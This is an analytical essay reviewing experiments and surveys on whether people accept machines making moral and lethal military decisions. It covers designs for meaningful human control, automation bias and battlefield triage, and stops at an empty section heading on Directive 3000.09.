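*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports a series of online experiments in the United States and Canada that compared human and machine decision-makers in driving, parole, surgery and war. In the military story, a US drone over Baghdad detects a man in a crowded suburb who matches the description of a known terrorist. Some participants read that Colonel Jones decides to fire a missile at him. Others read that CompNet, an autonomous computer system, makes the same decision. The missile misses the man and kills four children on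 their way to school.

Participants then rated statements such as that the colonel or the computer should be forbidden from making such decisions. Bigman and Gray combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning that participants found it more permissible for the colonel or the computer to decide.

| Version of the story | People recruited | Computer | Colonel |
|---|---|---|---|
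| Strike fails; story describes how each decider thinks and feels | 242 | 1.69 | 2.97 |
| Strike fails; story leaves this out | 243 | 1.65 | 2.77 |
| Strike fails for half the participants and succeeds for the rest | 485 | 1.90 | 3.53 |

The gap in the first version was large (d of about 1.2). That version described the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which may have prompted participants to reject it, but the gap was almost as large without the description (d = 1.03). In the third version, the strike succeeded, killing the terrorist and slightly injuring a few bystanders. Success raised both deciders' scores but did not significantly change the gap.

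The colonel's score after a failed strike was close to the middle of the scale, so participants were not enthusiastic about a human making this decision either. Part of the computer's low score therefore reflects how they felt about the strike. Their aversion to the machine is the difference between the two scores, which a poll about the computer alone would not measure.

The gap was wider for driving and parole (d of about 1.6 for each) than for war, and narrower for a risky operation on a child (0.79 when the child died and 0.62 when he recovered). The stories differ in too many ways to rank the four fields. Bigman and Gray also tested only decisions with moral stakes, and they acknowledge that people might be just as averse to machines making decisions without them.

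### Perceived mind

Bigman and Gray think people reject machines partly because machines seem to lack a complete mind. They asked participants to rate how much each decision-maker could think, plan and communicate (agency) and how much it could feel pain, happiness and fear (experience). In the first version of the military story, the computer scored 2.63 for agency and the colonel 3.62. For experience, the computer scored 1.16, almost the minimum, and the colonel 3.28. After Bigman and Gray adjusted for these ratings, the difference in permissibility was small and no longer significant.

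In all three military studies, experience accounted for more of the aversion than agency did, although in one the two were nearly equal. Engineers can make a machine better at planning and recognising targets, but if people object because it cannot grasp what a child's death means, greater accuracy will not address that objection, and the aversion may not fade.

This analysis does not show that perceived mind causes the aversion. Participants rated permissibility before they rated mind, so some may have denied that the computer had a mind to justify the rating they had already given. Experiments that varied how much mind a decider seemed to have provide better evidence. In one, every participant read about a human colonel, and his score was higher when the story gave him a strong capacity to think (3.27 versus 2.71) or to feel (3.24 versus 2.76).

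The same approach did little for a machine. In the surgery story, a computer spoke to some participants in an expressive voice and said it could feel emotions. Their average rating of its experience rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but its permissibility score barely changed (2.29 against 2.43, not significant). A machine that claimed to have feelings may have unsettled participants, and most still did not believe it. The data predate everyday conversation with language models, which may have changed how much mind people see in software.

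### Machines as advisers and experts

People accept machines more readily as advisers than as decision-makers. When 100 participants chose who should decide on the child's operation, 64 chose the doctor with the computer's advice, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer.

Greater expertise also made people more willing to choose a machine, but only when they could compare it directly with a human. When a doctor and a computer both succeeded 75 percent of the time, only 7 percent of participants chose the computer. The share was 72 percent when the computer's success rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was still 75 percent.

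In another version, each participant rated only the doctor or only the computer, with a success rate of either 75 or 95 percent. The computer scored lower on average (2.49 against 2.94), and the higher success rate made no significant difference. Bigman and Gray take this as a sign that the aversion is hard to overcome. But the higher rate did not help the doctor either, so participants seem to have given success rates little weight for both, possibly because a rate is hard to judge without another to compare it with.

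All these tests of advice and expertise used the surgery story, so applying their results to weapons takes some caution. A surgeon and a patient want the same result, whereas the people at risk from a missile have not agreed to the strike and may gain nothing from it. A computer's better record might therefore persuade the army that fires the missile more easily than the people who live where it lands.

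### Losing confidence after an error

Algorithm aversion is a preference about whose advice to follow. People who show it prefer a human's judgment even after seeing an algorithm do better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) demonstrated it in *Algorithm Aversion*, in five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done from their application data. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

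Before the paid part, some participants saw how accurate the model was over 15 practice forecasts, some saw how accurate they were, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay. They could earn a dollar for each of ten forecasts that came close enough to the truth.

Human errors were on average 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the student task, and 90 to 97 percent larger in another task about airline passengers. But in all four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This included people who had seen both sets of forecasts, although 83 percent of them had seen the model outperform the human.

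This may be because seeing the model's forecasts lowered people's confidence in it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

People who had not seen the model perform trusted it more than they trusted themselves, so they had no general preference for human forecasts. In Bigman and Gray's experiments, however, participants objected to a machine making moral decisions before it had made any mistake, and even after it had succeeded. Algorithm aversion might lead an officer to welcome targeting software and then abandon it after seeing it make one error, even though human analysts make more errors. An officer who objected on moral grounds would refuse from the start to let the software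 choose targets.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite, with people preferring algorithmic judgment to human judgment. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Moral stakes may also matter. Feier and colleagues cite experiments in which people were reluctant to let an algorithm make choices that affected someone else's money, but participants in their own study delegated to a machine about as readily as to a person.

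### Choosing a convoy route

Conflicting advice from a human and a machine can be fatal. In 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide. Automated systems told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, apparently unaware of the other plane's path, told the first crew to descend as well. They obeyed the controller, and the planes collided.

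Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, studied conflicts between human and automated advice with a simulated military convoy. Forty participants chose a route using an automated map and advice from a human, who favoured a different road. As the danger of attack increased, participants followed the human less often, which suggests that they relied more on the map. Their answers about whom they intended to rely on did not show this shift.

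This seems to contradict the idea that people want a human when lives are at stake, but a later experiment did not reproduce the result. Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016), in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, gave a similar task to 126 students and found no significant difference in how often they followed the human adviser and the map. Students who saw more risk in the situation trusted the human more, and those who felt a heavier workload trusted the map less. Pearson and colleagues also criticised the earlier experiment because its sample was small and the quality of the human's advice may have varied between trials.

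The two experiments measured slightly different things. Lyons and Stokes changed the level of danger and recorded which route people took, while Pearson and colleagues asked students how risky the situation felt and related the answers to their trust. The map was also unlike a machine that makes moral decisions, because it showed past bomb sites and enemy territory and left participants to work out which route it supported.

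*Leading the Convoy* compares 126 students with 29 members of US special operations forces. The soldiers were significantly more likely than the students to choose a third route, which neither the human nor the map recommended. They also saw less risk and found the task less demanding. Their average age was 38 and the students' was 19, so age may explain part of the difference. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of using students to predict whose advice soldiers will take.

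### Support for autonomous weapons

Opinion polls usually find that most people oppose autonomous weapons. About 55 percent of US adults opposed them in a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, as did about 61 percent of respondents in international polls that Ipsos conducted for Human Rights Watch. These figures have some legal importance because the Martens Clause, a provision of the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, refers to the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners for a ban argue that autonomous weapons violate the clause.

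Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, questioned what such polls measure. His *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) pointed out that people who oppose all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones, whatever they think of autonomy. Many people have also never formed an opinion on the subject, so their answers may be unstable. His *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) therefore used experiments that described particular situations. Opposition weakened considerably when autonomous weapons were more useful than the alternatives.

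Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), noting that even unsure respondents in her survey leaned towards caution. Much of this dispute comes from asking different questions. A general poll measures what people think before they are offered any benefit, while an experiment tests what benefit would change their minds. A majority could sincerely oppose autonomous weapons and still accept one that would save their own troops.

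In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) tested which concerns matter most. They asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated operation against insurgents, in which a commander could send a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Five versions of the story differed in each drone's risk of hitting the wrong target and in whether they named someone who would be responsible for civilian deaths.

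Participants generally preferred the remote-controlled drone. But when the autonomous drone had even a slightly lower risk of misidentifying a target, support shifted quickly and significantly towards it. A statement that military leaders would be responsible for civilian deaths did not increase support. A follow-up survey provided only limited evidence that people who cared more about violations of human dignity were more opposed.

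Rosendorf and colleagues distinguish contingent objections, which depend on the limits of current technology, from non-contingent ones, such as the belief that automated killing is inherently immoral. Their results suggest that contingent objections are stronger among Americans. But participants compared two drones side by side, as Bigman and Gray's participants did when they switched to the more accurate computer. People who read about a single autonomous weapon in the news can't make this comparison and may react less to its accuracy. They may also doubt the army's figures, whereas experimenters ask participants to take the figures as given.

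### Soldiers and people in other countries

Carpenter (2013) reports in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* that people with military ties were more opposed to these weapons than the general public. Active-duty troops were the most opposed, although supporters of the weapons sometimes argue that decisions about them belong to the military. Soldiers may know better than civilians how often plans and equipment fail, and they may also dislike a machine that could replace them. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly found that participants seemed more willing to bet against another person's forecasts than against their own.

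Carpenter's finding is old, and general-population surveys usually reach few serving troops. The finding also concerns weapons that act alone, so it does not imply that soldiers reject advice from software.

*Mind over Metal* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, 2026) extended the research on targeting risk from the United States to Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This removes one doubt about the American experiments, that hatred of the enemy might have inflated support. Overall support was highest in China.

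*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Three involved no lethal force, such as recommending safe evacuation routes. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

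In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest. But its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. These results look far more favourable than those of the earlier polls, partly because the question described a defensive weapon. A drone that hunts people in a city would probably have been rated lower.

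Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support, and the rest was among people in the same country. Support was higher in China and Taiwan, where people also distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses. Reluctance to criticise the armed forces in a survey may partly explain the high Chinese support in both studies, but it would not explain the Taiwanese results.

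Jungherr and colleagues also measured principled opposition by asking how strongly people agreed, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agreed more strongly were less supportive of the fully autonomous lethal system, but across all six uses combined, principled opposition barely predicted support. The best predictor was the belief that AI benefits society, followed by a general willingness to use military force. The moral objection therefore seems to apply much more to machines that kill on their own than to software that advises a human.

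Ipsos collected these answers in January 2026, a month before the war against Iran began, so they do not reflect reactions to the school strike in Minab. News of the strike could have increased doubts about targeting software even among people who accepted the reports that human error was to blame.

### Civilians in war zones

Most of this research leaves out the people with the most at stake, and almost all the participants judged weapons that were unlikely ever to be aimed at them. Jungherr and colleagues note that they did not survey people in active conflict zones, such as Ukraine. Bigman and Gray recruited only Americans and Canadians, and the experiment in four countries took place far from where autonomous weapons are most likely to be used.

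Civilians in a war zone may not share these views. A family living beside a military base might care most about the error rate and prefer whichever attacker, human or machine, makes fewer mistakes. Another might consider death by a machine's decision a further insult, or reject both options because it wants no attack at all. Civilians under bombardment might welcome an autonomous system that shoots down incoming drones. A useful survey would have separate questions about weapons that protect the respondents and weapons that could strike them. It could begin with refugees, who are easier to reach safely.

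How much weight designers should give these preferences is a separate moral question. But campaigners or governments that appeal to "public conscience" need to specify which public they mean, because a majority opinion in Ohio does not represent the views of people in Minab.

### Whether the preference will last

Many people choose differently when given information about accuracy. They may have objected to the machine only because they expected it to make mistakes, or they may also have a moral objection that a large enough benefit outweighs. A study can distinguish these explanations by offering a human and a machine that perform equally well, since someone who worries only about mistakes would have no reason to prefer either.

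In Bigman and Gray's surgery experiment, 93 percent of participants chose the doctor over the computer when both had a success rate of 75 percent. If they believed the figures, most had some objection to the computer besides doubts about its competence. The objection was probably weak for many people, because only 28 percent of those offered a more accurate computer still chose the doctor. Unless they disbelieved the figures, these participants accepted 20 fewer successes in every 100 operations to keep a human in charge.

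An enemy's use of autonomous weapons can also increase support. Horowitz made this point in a talk and said that moral qualms disappear once adversaries are developing the technology, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News. "Disappear" may be too strong, since people can accept a weapon out of fear and still think it wrong. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw greater risks in AI were somewhat more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they feared falling behind. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, support was also slightly higher among people who distrusted Russia more. These are correlations from a single survey, so they cannot show whether fear of an enemy changed anyone's mind. If it did, that support might fall again after a treaty that bound both sides.

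Experience with a system can reduce support for it as well as increase it. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments lost confidence in a model that forecast better than they did after seeing it make mistakes. Doubts about competence should fade as machines improve, but soldiers who see the remaining errors may be slow to notice the improvement. Soldiers may also get less feedback than participants in a laboratory task who see the correct answer after every forecast. A drone crew may never learn whether the people it killed were fighters, so it could keep too much confidence in a bad system or lose confidence in a good one after a single publicised mistake. To find out which happens, researchers would have to follow units for months and compare the soldiers' confidence with the error rates of the system and of human analysts doing the same work.

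## Which decisions a machine teammate may be given

Armed forces have to give machines their roles before anyone has spent months studying how units use them. One way to choose is to start from what people want:

1. People want humans to make the moral decisions in war.
2. Designers of military machines should respect this preference.
3. If machines only supply information or make recommendations, humans will make the moral decisions.
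4. Machines should therefore have only these advisory roles.

Surveys broadly support the first statement for decisions to kill, but many people change their minds when a machine is more accurate. The other steps are more doubtful.

### Mistaken and conflicting preferences

Putting a human in charge may not lead to fewer mistakes, even though some people prefer it for that reason. Some warships carry Goalkeeper, a gun system that can fire at incoming missiles on its own. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues explain in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) that crews use this mode only in open water, where falling debris does less harm, and against fast missiles that are easy to identify. If the gun could only advise, a sailor might approve the shot too late, and the crew would die because other people preferred a human to decide.

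Many people object on moral grounds to machines killing people, whatever the error rate. A defender of the argument could cite this objection, but it only supports keeping humans in charge of decisions to kill people, not limiting every machine to advice. It hardly applies to a gun that shoots at missiles.

An American officer's account shows how a human decision can be valuable even when it is wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Army Ranger describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

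Ramos argues that in close combat on the ground a machine may inform a lethal decision but should never make it. His own mistake is poor evidence that humans judge better, and he accepts that software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have helped. But he could answer for the shot, which software could not do. This is a reason to want a human to decide, whether or not humans are more accurate. It is not decisive, because an officer can also answer for deploying a machine, although no one could then explain the particular shot as Ramos could.

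Preferences also conflict. Van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers walk through a virtual mission on a treadmill, working with a dog-shaped robot after an explosion in a block of flats. Several thought human control was important but did not want the extra work of approving many of the robot's activities. A family living in the flats, however, might want a soldier to approve every door the robot opens.

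One could give priority to the family, because they never agreed to the risk. But a soldier who has to approve every door may have less attention for the decision that could kill the family. It would be better for the robot to ask for approval only before it does something that could seriously harm someone, and to settle its other decisions in advance. Even then, the soldier's approval protects the family only if the soldier can tell when the robot is wrong.

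### Following a robot's random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily an unreliable machine can change a human's decision. The researchers reminded participants in a simulated drone mission that a mistake could kill children. Participants then saw eight aerial images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

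| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision implied by their first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, people deferred to a life-sized robot about as often as to its image on a screen. Online, people changed their identification in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a humanlike robot and 65.1 percent of those with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. Removing a machine's face and voice would therefore do little to prevent this deference.

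Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They were unsure of their memory and never learned which answers were correct, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. The study shows that a human can make the final decision and still do worse than without the machine. It does not show that people defer more to a machine than to a person, because it had no human adviser for comparison.

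Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Their participants had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, so committing first is not enough. A pause would probably help more if people could use it to look for new evidence.

### Automation bias among civilians and cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seven or ten seconds whether an aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's, a task that resembles a junior soldier's work. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

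People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch their answer after AI advice. Their estimated probability of switching was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

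These percentages measure reliance, which includes switching to correct advice. Participants had identified only 53 percent of the aircraft correctly during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer. The curve is more useful for deciding who needs training than for estimating how many people would accept a wrong target.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the estimated probability of switching to an AI's wrong answer was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well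 tested as when it was still in testing, while the matched civilians switched at almost the same rate for both.

The cadets may have learned this caution in training, but the experiment does not establish that. They were better at the task from the start, although adjusting for practice performance did not remove the difference. The surveys were also three years apart.

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that cadets and civilians were equally prone to algorithm aversion, because both rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is probably much too high. Each cadet played five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so the cadets would have had about 524 easy rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to wrongly count as aversion the rounds in which a cadet was already right, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer.

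The cadets' results look far more reassuring than Holbrook and colleagues'. One likely reason is that the cadets could check an aircraft's wings and tail against a guide, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory. If so, an officer who can examine fresh images of a target has a real chance of catching an error, but one who sees only a label and a percentage does not. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so researchers would need to test this explanation in a single experiment that varies whether participants can check.

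Greater accuracy could make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 500 good recommendations has little reason to check the next one carefully.

Rejecting a machine's correct output can be as deadly as accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 although, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian airliner. In 2003 errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification of aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of relying on the automated settings. A rule of always trusting the machine, or always trusting the operator, would have prevented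 only one of these kinds of error.

### Moral advice from a robot

Moral decisions, unlike aircraft identification, often have no right answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied whether a machine can also influence a soldier's values. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. They then faced a dilemma with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians while all the soldiers died (six million deaths) to saving the soldiers while the civilians died (four million deaths).

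After the cadets chose, their assistant recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 changed their choice: 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. The assistant then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen ended up back at their original choice.

Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answer only because the researchers asked again. It is also reasonable to change one's mind after good advice. But many cadets changed their answer in response to each of two opposite recommendations in a row, and the robot influenced them about as much as the human did. A cadet who formally makes a moral decision may therefore take much of the answer from whoever advised them last. Tossell and colleagues recommend that designers present competing values together, so that a commander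 sees the case for the soldiers and the case for the civilians before choosing.

### The hearing of September 2026

Witnesses gave members of Congress a similar warning at a hearing on 16 September 2026. They said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This was probably the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission's witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university, and its hearing record includes a New York Times article from August about a drone that killed three Ukrainians while guided only by AI.

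The warning matters because politicians often treat a human's presence as enough. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was confident that a human is in the loop during military strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. He may be right, but his assurance means only that someone approves each strike. It may satisfy voters who want human judgment even if the person approving the strike doesn't exercise any.

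Just Security warns that oversight could become "a procedural formality" if operators lose the skill and confidence to question AI. It cites reports that Israeli operators treated the recommendations of Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants in Gaza, almost like human decisions. But Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use probably reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, those commanders deserve more of the blame for mistaken strikes, and the operators less.

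### Meaningful human control through team design

Meaningful human control means that a human has the information, time and authority to change the outcome, and does more than approve it. Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO try to turn this idea into a method for designing teams. In their method, humans make every moral decision, meaning any that affects values such as life, safety or privacy. A machine may carry out such a decision once a human has made it.

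It can be hard to tell whether a machine is carrying out a decision or making one. A guided torpedo carries out the decision of the crew that chose its target. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship has a little more room for error. An uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat seems to be making the decision itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary and leave it to experts to judge how freely a machine interprets its orders.

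They distinguish two times at which humans can exercise control. With prior control, people decide before the moral problem arises, when they have time to think but must guess at the circumstances. With real-time control, they decide when it arises, when they may know the circumstances but have little time. Take a surveillance drone that could invade civilians' privacy by flying low. The team could divide the work in several ways:

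- A human watches the drone's video and takes over if civilians appear. This fails if the human stops paying attention.
- A human decides before the flight that the drone must stay high above civilians. This fails if the rule does not fit what the drone finds.
- A human sets the rule beforehand and can adjust it during the flight. This costs more attention but corrects some bad guesses.
- The drone's software recognises a morally sensitive situation and asks a human to decide. This fails if the software does not recognise the situation.

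Van Diggelen and colleagues generally favour making as many decisions as possible in advance while leaving room for late changes. Such a plan also helps investigators assign blame, because it records who set which rule. Real-time control can make blame harder to assign. If a machine suddenly hands over a decision that nobody has time to understand, the operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for an outcome they had little control over.

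Their definition excludes any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. This would rule out most recommendations, and it conflicts with one of their own team designs, in which software predicts collateral damage for a human who then decides. A more workable requirement is that the human can reach an independent judgment and act on it.

One proposal for evaluating a team is to measure how much control people feel they have, whether they have the expertise, time and information to decide well, and whether they later consider the team's actions ethical. The feeling of control is the least reliable of these measures. In Holbrook and colleagues' study, online participants became slightly more confident on average after changing their answer to match a robot that answered at random. A direct test would be to insert known errors into an exercise and count how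 many the operators catch. If they catch few, the commander should give them better evidence and more time, or take the machine out of that role.

Designers can also limit where a machine operates. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that an army might allow armed ground robots on open battlefields but ban them from cities, where civilians are more likely to be. This limit should be acceptable to people who fear for civilians but accept Goalkeeper at sea. If no setting is acceptable, the army should not use the system.

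### Humans as handlers

Wood compares military AI to working dogs and proposes giving one person lasting responsibility for a machine, which team design does not do by itself when it assigns tasks. He wants to replace the words "user" and "deployer" with "handler".

Wood defines AI as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Systems that adapt in this way will always be somewhat unpredictable, so he thinks a list of instructions cannot prepare a soldier to use them in combat. The soldier needs judgment that comes from working with the system.

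This approach makes blame clearer, because everyone knows before a mission who is in charge of the machine. It also suits people who want an identifiable human behind a lethal decision. But a software update can change a machine overnight far more than a dog would change between patrols, leaving the handler's knowledge out of date. A handler who is not told about the update, or cannot train with the new version, should not take the blame for its behaviour. The comparison with dogs also works poorly for a swarm of hundreds of drones, which no one can know individually.

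### Run-time assurance, documentation and joint training

Lyons and colleagues proposed remedies in 2023 that depend less on one person's vigilance. Run-time assurance, separate software that can block a model's outputs, would let a team enforce a limit that a human set in advance, such as a ban on attacks near hospitals. People would then have to trust the limit and its tests more than the model, which helps when nobody can fully explain the model. After a failure, investigators could ask who set the limit and whether it worked.

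However, a safeguard can fail if its data are wrong. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) describes two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max in which a faulty sensor led flight-control software to force the aircraft into repeated dives. The first crash killed all 189 people on board. The software was not AI, but the crashes show what can happen when an automatic correction overrides people because of one bad reading. A filter meant to protect hospitals and schools would likewise have missed the school in Minab if it had relied on the same outdated entry.

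The documentation that Lyons and colleagues want from developers can help a commander decide how far to trust a system, and it strengthens the case for blaming a commander who uses the system outside its stated limits. It can also protect the supplier unfairly. A manual that warns against every imaginable use gives the commander no guidance, but the supplier can still cite it in its own defence after an accident.

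Joint training can make such warnings usable, and Christianson and colleagues add that operators should learn about their own tendencies. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for example, drove faster and closer to the car in front than other drivers. An officer with a reliable targeting program might similarly accept riskier missions. Christianson and colleagues recommend introducing AI gradually and monitoring the performance of operators as well as machines, as air forces already do with aircrew. The West Point results are consistent with this advice, but a trial that trained only some of the cadets would be a stronger test.

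None of these measures guarantees that a human makes the moral decision. People who object only to mistakes may accept a well-tested machine with a reliable safeguard, while those who object to machines killing at all will not.

### Matching a machine to a trusted decision-maker

DARPA's In the Moment programme instead aims to build software that decides as a trusted human would. It deals with problems on which experts disagree, such as military triage (sorting wounded people by priority), so developers cannot simply train the software on correct answers.

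Matching begins with attributes, which are tendencies that affect a person's decisions. One medic may be more willing than another to risk rescuers' lives, or more inclined to prioritize the worst injured over those most likely to survive. Evaluators can measure these tendencies by giving a medic cases in which different tendencies lead to different choices. The software then has to choose as a person with those tendencies would.

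In a simplified example, a trusted medic scores 0.9 out of 1 for putting the worst injured first and 0.3 for accepting risk to rescuers. The software must choose between running into gunfire to reach a dying soldier, which scores 0.9 and 0.8 on these attributes, and treating the worst injured person already under cover, which scores 0.7 and 0.3. It chooses the second option because that differs from the medic's profile by only 0.2 on priority, while the first differs by 0.5 on risk. Evaluators can then test the match by giving the medic and the software the same new cases and comparing their choices.

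This gives people a reason to trust the machine with moral decisions, because they can know whose values it is supposed to follow. But a well-matched machine may copy the medic's mistakes, such as underestimating internal injuries, and colleagues who share the medic's outlook may be the last to notice. A good evaluation would therefore measure patients' survival as well as agreement and trust.

Blame is also harder to assign when software follows a medic's profile. The medic did nothing wrong by answering test questions honestly, and may be far away and unaware when the software makes a fatal choice. The commander should be responsible for choosing that profile for the mission, and the developer for how faithfully the software follows it. People who want a human to decide may not accept software that copies that human's tendencies, since it cannot recognize when an unusual case calls for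 an exception.

### Battlefield triage in four decision roles

Triage shows how a machine's role changes the consequences of the same mistake. Suppose a bomb wounds six people at a checkpoint. There is one medic, and a robotic vehicle can carry one patient at a time to a field hospital. Software uses cameras and body sensors to estimate how severe each person's injuries are. It misses a civilian woman's internal bleeding, so a soldier with a stable leg wound goes first, and the woman dies.

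| Machine's role | Who decides | Who is likely to face blame | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying information | The medic, using a display of vital signs | The medic, if the woman had visible symptoms; otherwise the supplier | The medic checks readings by hand but may keep using the display |
| Recommending | The medic, after seeing a ranking | The medic for accepting it, and the supplier for the error | The medic doubts the ranking and may ignore good advice later |
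| Acting unless vetoed | The software, unless the medic objects | The medic for not objecting, and whoever set the time limit | The medic watches the software and has less time for patients |
| Acting alone | The software, under rules that people set earlier | The commander who sent it, the supplier and the machine itself | The unit may withdraw the vehicle, even where no medic can go |

When the machine only displays information, the medic can still catch its errors by examining the woman. If she is pale and confused but her reading looks normal, a careful medic will suspect the sensor. Blaming the medic is fair only if such signs were present and the medic had time to notice them.

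A ranking saves time but may discourage that examination. The medic now has to notice the woman's symptoms and also disagree with a ranking that puts her fifth. The software could help by displaying the reasons for the ranking and any uncertainty in it, such as "no scan for internal bleeding", so that the medic has something specific to check.

Giving the medic only a veto leaves more control with the machine, and the veto is a safeguard only when the medic has time to use it. Suppose the vehicle leaves 20 seconds after the software chooses a patient unless the medic objects. A medic who is tightening a tourniquet cannot review the choice, so silence should not count as consent. The vehicle should wait for approval whenever the medic is busy, unless waiting is clearly more dangerous than leaving with the wrong patient.

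The case for letting the machine act alone is strongest when gunfire or a chemical leak keeps medics from reaching the wounded. Otherwise nobody would help them, and few people would accept that to keep a human in the decision. Humans can still set the machine's priorities in advance. Under the Geneva Conventions, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded person before another, so those priorities could not put a soldier first because of his uniform.

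Trust also depends on why the soldier went before the woman. If the sensor was too weak to detect the bleeding, this was a performance violation, and engineers could improve the sensor and test it. If the developers told the software to prefer soldiers, it was a moral violation. A better sensor would not fix this, and the medic would have reason to doubt every earlier ranking. The developers, or the officers who ordered the preference, would deserve the blame in any of the four roles.

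In this case, an advisory role is safest when the medic can examine the patients, and letting the machine act alone is easiest to justify when no one else can help. The preference for human decisions is a good reason to involve a medic where possible, but it does not justify leaving people to die when no medic can be involved.

### Directive 3000.09 and proposed changes

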